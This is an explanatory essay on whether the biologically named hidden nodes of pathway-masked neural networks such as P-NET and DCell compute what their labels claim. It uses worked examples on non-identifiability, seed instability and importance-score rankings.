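# Do the hidden nodes of biology-structured neural networks mean what their labels say?

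## How a hidden node comes to carry a biological name

A biology-structured neural network has hidden nodes and connections copied from a biological database. It takes measurements of genes as input and predicts an outcome, such as whether a prostate tumour has spread or how fast a yeast strain grows. The hidden nodes sit in layers between input and output, and each adds up the numbers it receives and passes on a result. In an ordinary network these nodes have no names, and nobody can say in advance what any one of them will compute. In a biology-structured network, each is named after a gene, a pathway or a cellular process and receives input only from nodes that the database links to it.

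Named nodes are attractive because researchers can rank them after training by their contribution to the prediction and treat the top-ranked ones as findings about the disease. They might conclude that a pathway has a part in metastasis, or that a gene may be worth targeting with a drug. These conclusions assume that a node called "cell cycle" has something to do with the cell cycle. That assumption is less safe than it looks, because researchers name the node before training the network on any data.

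Researchers call these models "visible", "knowledge-primed" or "biologically informed" neural networks. Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025), in *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, reviewed 86 papers on these models, more than half of them about cancer, and found no standard terminology. "Biologically informed neural network" can also mean a different kind of model, in which a network learns the terms of a differential equation from experimental data.

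### Gene sets, Gene Ontology and Reactome

A gene set is the list of genes that a database assigns to one pathway or process. Curators assemble these lists from published research, and designers of biology-structured networks take them from a few public collections. The connections in the best-known models come from Gene Ontology and Reactome.

Gene Ontology has three separate vocabularies, for biological processes, molecular functions and cellular components. Bourgeais, Zehraoui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep GONet*, used the biological process vocabulary to detect cancer from gene expression, the amount of RNA that each gene produces. The terms in this vocabulary form a hierarchy, with very specific functions at the bottom and a single root term at the top, and most links mean "is a". In the October 2019 version, 11,991 terms across 19 levels were connected to the genes on their measuring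 chip. A parent term inherits all the genes of its children, so the gene sets grow towards the top. Two high-level nodes with quite different names may therefore draw on many of the same genes.

The database also has gaps. A third of the probes on the chip (short DNA sequences that each measure one or several genes) had no Gene Ontology annotation, so a network wired strictly by the ontology would discard their measurements. To avoid this, Bourgeais and colleagues kept every possible connection and, during training, penalized the weights of those missing from the ontology, which most designers remove.

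Reactome is a curated database of pathways, which are groups of molecular reactions and interactions that together do some job in the cell. It records which genes take part in each pathway and which pathways belong to larger ones, so it too forms a hierarchy, from narrow pathways to broad processes. The choice of database changes which nodes exist, their names and which genes feed them. Selby and colleagues remark that researchers have done surprisingly little to study the effects of this choice.

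### A masked layer, step by step

The device that turns a database into a network is the masked layer. It computes its activations, the numbers that its nodes output for one sample, as

h = f((M∘W)x + b)

Here x is the list of input numbers, W is a table of adjustable weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and f is a fixed function applied to each node's sum. The mask, M, is a table of the same shape as W, with a 1 where the database has a link and a 0 where it has none. The sign ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so every weight without a link in the database becomes zero.

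Take four genes, A to D, and two pathways. The database assigns A, B and C to "cell cycle", and C and D to "DNA repair". The mask is then:

| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C | Gene D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cell cycle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DNA repair | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An ordinary layer between four genes and two nodes would have eight weights, but the mask leaves five. Suppose training sets the weights from A, B and C to the cell cycle node at 0.5, −0.2 and 0.4, and those from C and D to the DNA repair node at −0.6 and 0.8, with both offsets at zero. Let f be tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. A patient has mutations in A and C, so x = (1, 0, 1, 0). The cell cycle node adds 0.5 and 0.4 and outputs tanh(0.9), about 0.716. The DNA repair node's input is −0.6, so it outputs about −0.537. An output node multiplies these activations by its own weights, say 2 and −1, and adds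 the results to get 1.97. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts that sum into a probability of metastasis of 0.88.

Training now compares the output of 0.88 with the patient's record. If the tumour had metastasised, the usual penalty, called cross-entropy, is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If it had not, the penalty is −ln 0.12, or about 2.1. An algorithm works backwards through the network, shifting each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this many times over all patients. The mask keeps the weights of the three missing connections at zero throughout training.

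Nothing in this procedure measures the cell cycle. The data contain mutations and outcomes, but not how fast the patient's cells divide or how well they repair their DNA, so the penalty cannot take into account whether a node's activation matches its label. If a designer renamed the top row "cell death" and changed nothing else, the weights, activations and predictions would be the same. The database supplies the pattern of ones and zeros, and the node's label records where that pattern came from.

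### Two models: DCell and P-NET

Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function of a cell*, built DCell to predict yeast growth from the genes a strain lacks. They trained it on several million genotypes. The measurements came from a robotic system that constructs strains with combined mutations (*Technologies for whole-cell modeling*, 2023). DCell's hidden layers follow Gene Ontology and contain 2,526 subsystems, including protein complexes, processes and organelles. At the top is a single output neuron for growth.

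Each subsystem in DCell is a bank of neurons. Ma and colleagues used between 20 and 1,075 neurons per subsystem, reasoning that a cellular component often has several functions and a state too complex for one number. Selby and colleagues give six nodes per pathway, which disagrees with the original description. All neurons of a child subsystem connect to all neurons of its parent, so the mask applies to whole blocks of connections. A DCell label therefore refers to a list of numbers, and researchers must decide how to reduce that list to one number before they can call the subsystem "active". Ma and colleagues followed simulated gene deletions through the subsystems of the trained model and report that 484 subsystems account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

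P-NET predicts whether a patient's prostate cancer is primary or metastatic. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained and tested it on 1,013 prostate cancers, 680 primary and 333 resistant to hormone treatment. The network takes three inputs for each gene, which record whether the gene is mutated, whether the tumour has gained many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. All three feed into a single node for that gene. Links from Reactome connect the gene nodes to pathway nodes, which are arranged in five further layers from narrow pathways to broad ones.

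In *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*, Esser-Skala and Fortelny (2023) reran the published code and counted 9,229 genes and 3,073 pathways over the six layers, while Elmarakeby and colleagues reported 3,007 pathways. The masks leave the network with slightly over 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

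Unlike the toy network, both models also make predictions from intermediate layers, which bears on the labels. P-NET has a small predictive layer after each hidden layer, and its final prediction is the average of these layers' predictions. Each of these predictions adds to the penalty during training, and Elmarakeby and colleagues gave the later layers more weight because those have fewer nodes and fit the data less easily. According to Selby and colleagues, the idea first appeared in DCell, under the name "auxiliary layers". Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, kept the intermediate predictions when they rebuilt P-NET, but let training determine how much each one counts.

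Training therefore compares these models' predictions with data at several depths, but always with the same outcome, which is growth in DCell and primary or metastatic cancer in P-NET. An intermediate prediction in P-NET trains the layer beneath it to help distinguish the two groups of tumours. This affects a node named "cell cycle checkpoints" whether or not checkpoints distinguish the groups, and no part of the penalty compares the node's activation with the state of the checkpoints in the tumour.

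### From a trained network to a ranking

After training, researchers compute an importance score for each node, a number for how much the node contributes to the prediction. P-NET uses a method called DeepLIFT. It compares the network's response to a patient with its response to a reference input, for instance a patient with no alterations, and divides the difference among the nodes of a layer so that the shares add up exactly. If t is the output for the patient and t₀ the output for the reference, then

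t − t₀ = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

where C₁ to Cₙ are the scores of the layer's n nodes for that patient.

In the toy network, both pathway nodes are 0 for a reference patient without mutations, and so is the sum that enters the sigmoid. For the patient with mutations in A and C, that sum is 1.97. The cell cycle node contributes 2 × 0.716 = 1.43 and the DNA repair node contributes −1 × −0.537 = 0.54. SHAP, another common method, uses a rule from game theory. It switches the nodes from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each node brings. The toy network adds the two nodes' terms, so the order makes no difference and SHAP gives the same two numbers. In a deeper network, the two methods can disagree.

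These scores are for one patient, but describing the disease requires one score per node across patients. Elmarakeby and colleagues add up a node's scores over all the patients in the test set and then take the absolute value. Because they add first, positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose a second patient has a mutation in gene D only. The cell cycle node stays at 0 and scores 0, while the DNA repair node outputs tanh(0.8), about 0.664, and scores −0.664. Over both patients, the cell cycle node's score is 1.43, and the DNA repair node's is the absolute value of 0.537 − 0.664, which is 0.13. The DNA repair node ranks near the bottom even though it changed the prediction for both patients, because it changed them in opposite directions.

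P-NET also divides a node's score by its number of connections when that number is more than five standard deviations above the mean. Some genes belong to many pathways, partly because biologists have studied them so much, and Elmarakeby and colleagues wanted to keep such nodes from scoring highly just because they have many connections. Glettig and colleagues replaced DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients, which moves the input gradually from the reference to the patient's values and adds up the output's sensitivity along the way. An importance score therefore depends on the network, the attribution method, the reference and the rule for combining patients' scores.

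It also depends on chance. Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the random seed. Replicate networks have the same wiring and data but different seeds. Researchers usually judge their predictions by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen metastatic tumour a higher score than a randomly chosen primary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Elmarakeby and colleagues report 0.93 for P-NET, and Glettig and colleagues report a median of 0.91 for their version on the same task.

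The AUC evaluates only the output. To compare the importance scores that two networks give their nodes, one computes Pearson's correlation, R, between the two lists of scores, matched node by node. R is 1 if the scores in one list are a rising straight-line function of those in the other, −1 if they are a falling one, and near 0 if the lists have no linear relation. The lists (3, 2, 1) and (6, 4, 2) have a correlation of 1 although every score in the second is twice as large. A high AUC in both networks does not guarantee a high R between them, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that some of P-NET's scores change with the seed.

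### What a label can claim

Surveys of the field often leave the meaning of the labels unclear. *Deep Learning and Explainable AI*, a 2025 survey, states that hidden nodes "correspond directly to specific biological units". This could mean that a node has the right connections, that its activation follows the biological process, or that the process matters for the outcome when the node scores high. These three claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a node even if the others are false.

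The wiring claim, the modest one, is that the node named "DNA repair" receives input from the genes that the database assigns to DNA repair. Anyone can verify this by comparing the mask with the database, and if the designer copied the links correctly, it holds before and after training. Whether the database itself is right is a question for experimental biology. Bourgeais and colleagues encountered missing annotations, so even a faithful copy may omit relevant genes.

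The activation claim is that the node's output rises and falls with the named process from one sample to the next. *Incorporating biological structure into machine learning models in biomedicine* (2019) assumes something like this when it describes DCell's predictions as interpretable through the subsystems that an input activates. The claim can be false even if the wiring is correct. In the toy network, training might shrink the weights from A and B to almost nothing, and the cell cycle node would then indicate the state of gene C, which belongs equally to DNA repair. To support the activation claim, researchers need a measurement of the process itself, taken in the same samples and not used in training. They also need to show that the node tracks its named process more closely than it tracks others, since gene sets overlap and many processes in a tumour change together.

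Elmarakeby and colleagues compared each node's activation between primary and metastatic samples and found larger differences in the higher layers and among the highly ranked nodes. This is evidence that the nodes are linked to the outcome, a link that training rewarded, but it doesn't show whether a node tracks the biological process it is named after. In 2021, Bourgeais and colleagues likewise complained that papers on earlier networks did not clearly show whether neurons corresponded to the concepts attached to them.

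Gene nodes are easier to interpret than pathway nodes. A gene node in P-NET receives data on only one gene, so its activation can only reflect that gene's DNA alterations, which are not the same as the gene's activity in the cell. A pathway node combines many genes, with weights trained to predict metastasis.

Readers of these papers usually care about the importance claim, that a process matters for the disease in patients, but an importance score describes only the trained network. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* (2025) is careful to say that one can find the nodes with a high influence on the output and "speculate" that their terms are the most important. To get beyond speculation, a researcher first has to show that the score is a stable property of the model and data. It should recur in replicate networks and exceed the same node's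 score when the data contain no signal about the outcome. The researcher then has to disturb the process in cells or organisms and see whether the outcome changes.

Elmarakeby and colleagues took that last step for one gene, *MDM4*, which can inhibit the tumour suppressor p53. It ranked high in P-NET, although its role in treatment resistance was poorly understood. When they used CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, to deplete it in four prostate cancer cell lines, the cells' viability fell by about 50 to 80% within 12 days. This result supports an interest in *MDM4* more strongly than it supports the score as a measure of what drives metastasis, because the network had learned to separate primary from metastatic tumours, while the experiment measured the survival and growth of cells in a dish. The result also concerns a gene node, and a comparable test of a pathway label would have to disturb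 the whole pathway, confirm by measurement that this worked, and check that the node named after the pathway responds.

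## Why accurate prediction does not fix what a node computes

Training rewards a biology-structured network only for accurate predictions, and the wiring usually allows many ways to make them. These can differ in what a pathway node's activation means and even in which pathway looks important. The pathway nodes could still be trustworthy if the wiring allowed only one way of predicting accurately.

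### Identifiable quantities

Statisticians call a quantity inside a model identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, given the model's assumptions. For a neural network, write f_θ(x) for the prediction that a network with weights θ makes for input x. Write Q(θ) for the internal quantity of interest, which might be a weight, a node's activation for some patient or an importance score. Q is identifiable if

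f_θ(x) = f_θ′(x) for every x implies Q(θ) = Q(θ′)

Q is identifiable if any two settings of the weights that give the same predictions for every input also give the same Q. This condition applies to each quantity separately, so a pathway's activation may be unidentifiable even when its contribution to the output is identifiable.

This definition assumes that the researcher knows the correct output for every possible input, without noise. Data from a thousand patients put fewer limits on what a node could be computing. For example, if two neighbouring genes on a chromosome always gain extra copies together, the researcher cannot tell from the data how much of the effect comes from each gene.

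### Rescaling a node and flipping its sign

Suppose a hidden node computes f(w·x + b) and passes its output on through a weight v. If we multiply w and b by a positive number c and divide v by c, the next layer receives (v/c)·f(c(w·x + b)). This equals the original v·f(w·x + b) whenever f(cz) = c·f(z). That condition holds for linear nodes, which pass on their sum unchanged, and for nodes with the common ReLU function, which passes on positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. Each such node's activations can therefore be rescaled independently without changing the network's predictions, so an activation of 10 in one pathway and 1 in another is no evidence that the first pathway is more active.

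The tanh function allows rescaling only approximately, when sums are small. Doubling the sum from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, raises the output from about 0.100 to about 0.197. It allows an exact sign flip, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). In the toy network with four genes, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of the cell cycle node changes its output for the patient with mutations in genes A and C from 0.716 to −0.716. The node still contributes −2 × −0.716 = 1.43, so the prediction stays the same. A sigmoid node allows the same flip if a constant is added to the next layer's offset.

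Importance scores such as DeepLIFT stay the same under both changes, because they depend on the product of activation and outgoing weight. Interpretations of the activation itself are less reliable. For example, if a node has higher activations in metastatic tumours, a researcher might conclude that the pathway is more active there. A network with the signs reversed would make identical predictions, but the node would have lower activations in those tumours, which would suggest that the pathway is less active.

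In a fully connected layer, two nodes can swap places, with all their weights, without changing the output, so no position in the layer has a fixed role. The mask does prevent such swaps between pathway nodes with different gene sets, because they would require connections that it excludes. But the neurons inside one DCell subsystem share the same connections, so they can still swap with each other.

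### A gene that belongs to two pathways

Rescaling and sign flips leave the information in a node intact. Overlapping gene sets permit a more damaging change. Let pathway A contain genes 1 and 2, let pathway B contain genes 2 and 3, and let the outcome be y = g1 + 2·g2 + g3, where g1 to g3 are the measured values of the genes. Both pathway nodes are linear:

hA = g1 + a·g2

hB = g3 + (2 − a)·g2

y = hA + hB

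The number a is the part of gene 2's effect that runs through pathway A. It cancels in the sum, so every value of a gives perfect predictions for every patient. For a patient with g = (1, 3, 0), three choices of a give:

| a | hA | hB | y | Pathway with the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 | B |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 7 | A |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 7 | A |

hA and hB are also the DeepLIFT and SHAP scores of the two pathways when the reference patient has zeros for all genes. By these scores, the "important" pathway is B in one network and A in another, and we could not distinguish the two networks with any amount of data on patients and outcomes.

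Averaging over patients does not help. If the three genes vary independently, each with variance 1, then hA has variance 1 + a² and hB has variance 1 + (2 − a)². These variances are 1 and 5 when a = 0, and 5 and 1 when a = 2. The activations of pathway A in these two networks have a correlation of only 0.45.

Some designers allow only non-negative weights, which rules out sign flips. In the example, this narrows the range of a but does not determine its value. If negative weights are allowed, a can be −3, which gives hA = −8 and hB = 15. If they are not, a can be anything from 0 to 2, and the ranking still flips between the two ends of that range.

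Setting gene 2 to zero lowers this patient's prediction from 7 to 1 for every value of a. Any gene score that depends only on inputs and outputs, such as SHAP applied to the input genes, is therefore the same in all these networks. The ambiguity is in the pathway nodes, which are the reason for building the network.

It disappears from the importance scores if the gene sets do not overlap. Take gene 2 out of pathway B and write out all the weights:

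y = vA·(w1·g1 + w2·g2) + vB·w3·g3

Perfect prediction now requires vA·w1 = 1, vA·w2 = 2 and vB·w3 = 1. Pathway A must therefore contribute g1 + 2·g2, which is 7 for the same patient. The scale and sign of its activation can still vary with vA. The activation is 7 if vA = 1, 70 if vA = 0.1 and −7 if vA = −1.

Real gene sets overlap a great deal. *Pathway-Masked Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks Yield an Interpretable Transcriptomic Score*, a 2026 paper on colorectal cancer, describes a network with 76,925 links between 9,749 genes and 1,792 pathways. The median gene belongs to four pathways. In a linear network with this wiring, each link beyond a gene's first would add one free number like a, for a total of 67,176, not counting the scales of the pathways. The paper's network is not linear, so this count does not apply to it.

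Nonlinear nodes can remove this kind of freedom. Suppose both pathway nodes apply tanh before the network adds them. In patients with a very high g1, node A outputs nearly 1 and barely changes with gene 2. Any remaining response to gene 2 must come through pathway B, so we can use it to infer gene 2's weight there. But this works only if the data include patients with such extreme values. Where the sums stay small, tanh is almost a straight line and the linear example applies nearly unchanged.

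### Which solution training arrives at

Training has to stop at some value of a. In the linear example, the two links from gene 2 feed the same total, so the penalty has the same slope with respect to both weights. Each training step therefore shifts both weights by the same amount, and their difference never changes. If the random seed starts them at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 1.2 and 0.8, which add up to the required 2 and still differ by 0.4.

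Small starting weights therefore lead to a nearly even split, and replicate networks may resemble each other for that reason alone. If gene 2 acts only through pathway B in the cell, the replicates will all be wrong in the same way. Larger networks are less regular because their outgoing weights also change, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that P-NET's interpretations vary between training runs.

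A penalty on the weights can single out one solution. Designers often penalize the sum of the squared weights, and a² + (2 − a)² is smallest at a = 1. Another common penalty, the sum of absolute values, equals 2 for every a between 0 and 2, so it doesn't single out one solution here. Even when a penalty does, the choice is unrelated to biology. The squared penalty is smallest at a = 1 whatever gene 2 does in the cell.

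Nordenstorm and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically informed neural network models are robust to spurious interactions via self-pruning*, added false links to the wiring and found that training consistently gave them negligible weights. This is good evidence that a network can discard some wrong connections, but it doesn't guarantee that a network will discard them all. If the link from gene 2 to pathway A in the example were false, a penalty on squared weights would still leave it at its full weight of 1. Nordenstorm and colleagues regard their test as necessary but insufficient for trusting a network, and they consider perfect recovery unlikely in current models.

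P-NET's intermediate predictions exclude networks in which an early layer is useless for prediction until later layers have processed it, but they do not determine what each node within a layer contributes. Each intermediate prediction comes from what Glettig and colleagues call a prediction head, which combines all the pathways in its layer. In the example, the head could add hA and hB and predict y perfectly for every a. The head also does not fix a node's sign or scale, because its own weights can compensate.

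A separate head for each pathway would narrow the choice of a. If hA and hB each had to predict y alone, and the genes varied independently and equally, the best compromise would be a = 1, where each pathway accounts for 75% of the variance in y. This value would again come from the requirement to predict y, without any information about the pathways.

A different outcome is more informative than another prediction of the same one. Suppose the data include a second outcome z, and that z = 3·hA + hB. Written out in genes, this is

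z = 3·g1 + (2 + 2a)·g2 + g3

Genes 1 and 3 belong to one pathway each, so their effects on z give the weights 3 and 1. If gene 2 has an effect of 4 on z, then a must be 1. The calculation fails if the two pathways have equal weights in z, because a then cancels as before. It also assumes that both outcomes depend on the genes through the same two pathway activations, which would need separate evidence in real tissue.

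### Experiments with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct activations in patients, so researchers have turned to simulations where the correct activations are known. *The illusion of interpretability in biologically informed neural networks* (Caranzano, Sanavia and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) uses two networks, a teacher and a student. The teacher is a biology-structured network with known weights, and its outputs serve as the data. The student has the same wiring but learns its weights from those outputs. Researchers can then compare the student's gene-to-pathway weights and pathway activations with the teacher's.

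Caranzano and colleagues made the conditions as favourable as they could by using noise-free data and a student network from the correct class of models, with the same sparse wiring as the teacher. They report that the student can reproduce the teacher's input-output mapping perfectly and still recover neither its weights nor its activations. This happened in classification, regression and survival tasks, where the network predicts the time until an event such as death, and it persisted when they varied the biological structure and the depth of the network. They conclude that the cause is non-identifiability rather than poor optimization or excess parameters.

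This result is a serious problem for the activation claim because it arose under ideal conditions. Studies of patients add noise, missing annotations and pathways that work differently from any network layer, and none of these makes recovery easier. How much the result undermines the claim depends on what counts as failure, and the abstract gives neither figures nor the measure of recovery. Comparing weights one by one would count a rescaled node as a failure even if its contribution were exactly right. Correlating the teacher's activations with the student's would be unaffected by scale, but it would count a flipped sign against the student unless one took the absolute value. The abstract also makes no claim about importance scores. The shared-gene example proves that a ranking can flip without any loss of accuracy, but it doesn't show how often trained networks differ that much.

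Some methods do recover a network's weights from its outputs. *Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) presents a method that trains several oversized student networks on one teacher network's outputs and reconstructs the teacher's neurons from theirs, except for ambiguities such as the sign of a neuron's weights. *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries* (2025), which refines the method, cites a proof that students that match the teacher on every input copy the weights of its neurons, up to various symmetries. So a perfect match in predictions does not always leave the inner workings arbitrary. If a student's predictions match its teacher's but its weights differ by more than these symmetries, one would suspect that its nodes are nearly linear or that the two networks agree only on the kind of inputs in the data.

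These methods also rely on being able to query the teacher with any input, which isn't possible in medicine. The 2025 paper is about choosing the most informative inputs. A yeast geneticist can construct some of the informative strains, but an oncologist is limited to the combinations of mutations that patients happen to have.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with the connectome, the wiring diagram of a nervous system. In a talk announced on the seminar platform World Wide, the speaker describes student and teacher networks with the same connectivity but different neuron and synapse properties. The connectome is often not enough to determine the activity of a network that performs a given task. Recordings from a small subset of the neurons can remove the ambiguity, which suggests that measuring a few pathways in a biology-structured network might also help determine the activity of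 the unmeasured ones.

A plant simulation gave a more favourable result for biology-structured networks. In *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data*, Kontolati, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) used differential equations to simulate how long a side bud takes to grow out, based on sucrose and three hormones (auxin, cytokinin and strigolactone). The network received 1,600 genes as input and had one subnetwork for each of the four substances, wired to the correct genes. The team, which included three people at Bayer Crop Science, did not give the network the form of the equations. In the version relevant here, they trained it only on the outcome, with 10% noise.

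After training the network on 1,994 simulated plant lines, they compared each node's activation with the true level of its substance in 20,000 new lines. The absolute correlation was 0.93 for sucrose, 0.88 for auxin and 0.87 for cytokinin, but only 0.15 for strigolactone. The sign of the correlation varied randomly between seeds, as expected from the symmetry argument, but its size was stable. Kontolati and colleagues cite the preprint by Caranzano and colleagues on this point and decline to treat the activations as biological measurements.

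They also ranked the nodes by fixing each one a standard deviation above and below its average and recording the change in the predicted outcome. Sucrose and cytokinin had the largest effects, followed by auxin and then strigolactone, which matches how much each substance contributes to the outcome in the simulated equations. The network produced this correct ranking even though it had failed to recover the signs of its nodes and had almost entirely failed to recover strigolactone. A plausible explanation for the strigolactone failure is that the hormone operated in a range where more or less of it made little difference to the bud, so tracking it would have done little to improve the network's predictions.

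The case is easy, with four nodes and complete knowledge of which genes belong to each. Kontolati and colleagues overreach when they call the size of the correlation an invariant of the learned function, because stability across seeds shows only where training tends to end up. An invariant would have to be the same in every network with the same predictions, but in the shared-gene example, pathway A's activations in two perfect networks can correlate at 0.45. Their simulation does refute the claim that training on outcomes alone always leaves the nodes meaningless. The preprint's result is an equally good reason not to assume that such training makes the nodes meaningful in a network with thousands of overlapping pathways. That result comes from researchers who had already criticised these models, some of them in *Sparsity is All You Need* (2025), so the two papers are not independent.

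### Several explanations of one network

So far the difficulty has been that different weights can produce the same predictions. In mechanistic interpretability, the weights are known exactly, and researchers try to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, usually ones whose nodes have no labels. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the field's own criteria lead to a single explanation of a given network.

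They trained a network with two hidden layers of three nodes each to compute XOR, a logical function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One can build XOR from simpler steps in several ways, for instance as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The network was small enough to check every possible sub-network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly by themselves. For each of these, they found an average of 536 ways to interpret its nodes as logical steps that were consistent with the activations.

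They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching the network for groups of nodes that matched an algorithm's intermediate steps. The match had to hold even when they replaced activations with those from other inputs. This is a demanding causal test, but 159 matches passed it perfectly, including matches to both algorithms. The median number of explanations based on sub-networks rose from 38 in networks with two nodes per layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out either.

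Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. This fits the calculation with a second outcome, although results from tiny networks that compute logical functions may not hold for models of tumours.

With a mask, the designer decides in advance which node stands for which pathway, which is part of what these researchers had to search for. But the mask does not determine what the node's activation represents. In the version of the example without overlap, pathway A computes g1 + 2·g2, and its contribution is unambiguous. If the genes vary independently with equal variance, this sum has a correlation of 0.89 with gene 2 alone, so "gene 2" would describe the node about as well as the pathway's name does.

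Méloux and colleagues also ask whether an explanation needs to be unique at all. They argue that someone who wants to predict or control a network can accept several explanations if each works for that purpose, and they recommend stating the purpose openly. If the aim is understanding, they suggest stricter causal criteria, or testing an explanation in several independent ways. Even someone with a practical aim needs tests that a meaningless explanation would fail. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a follow-up led by Méloux, the researchers gave the language model BERT entirely random weights and analysed its activations on a text-sentiment task. Two standard methods still found highly significant "explanations".

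In a biology-structured network, whether the value of a matters depends on how the reader will use the ranking. A clinician who wants to know whether a tumour has spread can ignore it, since every version of the network makes the same prediction. A biologist deciding which pathway to block needs to know it, because it changes the predicted effect of blocking. For the patient with g = (1, 3, 0), fixing hA at zero lowers the prediction from 7 to 6 if a = 0, and from 7 to 0 if a = 2. Both networks predict every patient correctly, so to choose between them the biologist would have to block the pathway in living cells or measure its activity directly.

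## Retraining the same network from different random starts

Several sets of weights can fit the same patient data equally well. Training the network again from another random seed is the simplest way to see how much they differ. If a node's importance score changes, the published score was specific to one training run. If it stays the same, it is at least a stable product of the data, the wiring and the training procedure, though it may still have little to do with the node's label.

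### The seed test

The researcher changes only the seed and keeps the patients, their division into training and test sets, the mask, the training settings and the method of computing scores fixed. Programmers often write the seed into the code so that others can reproduce a result. P-NET's code contains two such numbers, 234 and 20080808, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny had to modify two files before they could choose others. Besides the starting weights, a seed often controls other random choices, which may include the order in which the algorithm processes the patients and which nodes it switches off during training (dropout).

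The researcher then confirms that the replicate networks predict equally well on the same test patients. A much lower AUC would be a good reason to ignore a replicate's scores, but there is no such reason if the AUCs match, because a random seed has no biological meaning and isn't a setting that anyone should tune. Esser-Skala and Fortelny therefore consider every replicate's scores as plausible as the published ones.

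Two networks with the same AUC can make errors on different patients, and their nodes may then differ because the networks compute different functions. The networks may also compute the same function by different internal routes, as in the example of a gene shared by two pathways. Correlating their predictions patient by patient helps distinguish these cases. Training on more patients should bring differing predictions closer together, but it cannot remove internal differences that don't affect the output.

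The last step is to match the nodes by name and compare their scores. Pearson's correlation, R, compares the scores themselves. The overlap of the top k nodes is usually given as a Jaccard index, the number of nodes that appear in both top lists divided by the number that appear in at least one. The spread of a node's rank is the distance between its best and worst positions across replicates. Here are invented scores for six nodes in three replicates:

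| Node | Replicate 1 | Replicate 2 | Replicate 3 | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 4 | 1, 1, 3 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 10 | 2, 6, 1 |
| C | 1.3 | 1.1 | 5 | 3, 5, 2 |
| D | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 4, 4, 4 |
| E | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 5, 3, 5 |
| F | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 6, 2, 6 |

Replicates 1 and 2 have an R of 0.997 because of node A alone; the other five nodes are in exactly the opposite order. The two top-three lists share only A, so their Jaccard index is 1/5, or 0.2. Replicates 1 and 3 have the same top three nodes, which gives a Jaccard index of 1, but their R is only 0.07. Node D has the steadiest rank but never reaches the top three.

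Another measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of node pairs that are in the same order in both lists minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is −0.33 for replicates 1 and 2 and 0.73 for replicates 1 and 3, almost the reverse of the pattern in R. A biologist who plans to follow up the top few nodes in the laboratory should compare the overlap with the amount expected by chance. Two random top-ten lists from a layer of 20 nodes would share five nodes on average.

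Such disagreements also occur with real data. *Benchmarking computational methods for multi-omics biomarker discovery in cancer* (2026) compares gene rankings across five divisions of the same dataset. A method called DIABLO had the most consistent rankings over the full list of genes, but some deep-learning methods were more consistent among the top-ranked genes. Each division has different training patients, so the differences between rankings don't come from the random seed alone.

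Researchers have mostly applied the seed test to importance scores, so its results are mostly about the importance claim. To test the activation claim, one would correlate a node's activations in two replicates over the same patients and take the absolute value of the correlation, because its sign is arbitrary. Testing the wiring claim this way is unnecessary because all replicates have the same mask.

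### P-NET trained fifty more times

Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET with seeds 0 to 49, using 80% of the tumours for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They did this on a laptop with a four-core processor, so limited computing power is a weak reason for publishing a model of this size without replicates. The replicates predicted about as well as the original network.

Many nodes had similar scores in the replicates and the original, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, which contain the broadest pathways, the node that ranked first in the published network ranked second in the replicates. This change would mean little if the top two nodes were nearly tied. But anyone who took the top pathway of each layer as the main finding would probably have named a different one if Elmarakeby and colleagues had chosen another seed.

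Esser-Skala and Fortelny attribute the variation to the number of informative inputs. When several inputs carry similar information about metastasis, the starting weights influence which of them the network relies on, and this affects the scores of the nodes further up. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* gives a similar explanation for pathway nodes. Because these nodes share genes, training can use several routes from the genes to the output.

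### DTox and its negative correlations

DTox was much less stable. Hao, Romano and Moore designed it to predict whether a chemical compound is active in a toxicity assay (*Knowledge-guided deep learning models of drug toxicity improve interpretation*, 2022). A separate program first infers from the compound's structure how it is likely to interact with 361 proteins. DTox takes these values as input and passes them through a hierarchy of Reactome pathways. Each pathway has one to 20 neurons, depending on its size. Hao and colleagues trained one model for each of 15 assays. The models had an average of 412 pathway modules and 45,623 parameters.

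Hao and colleagues computed importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the network's output. At each step, the method divides a node's relevance among the nodes that feed it, keeping the total the same. When they varied two settings of this procedure, the resulting sets of important paths through the network had an average Jaccard index of 0.70. Two sets of equal size with that index share about 82% of their members. This suggests that the choice of settings has a fairly small effect on which paths are considered important. However, the settings take effect only after training, so the comparison does not test whether another training run would have produced the same paths.

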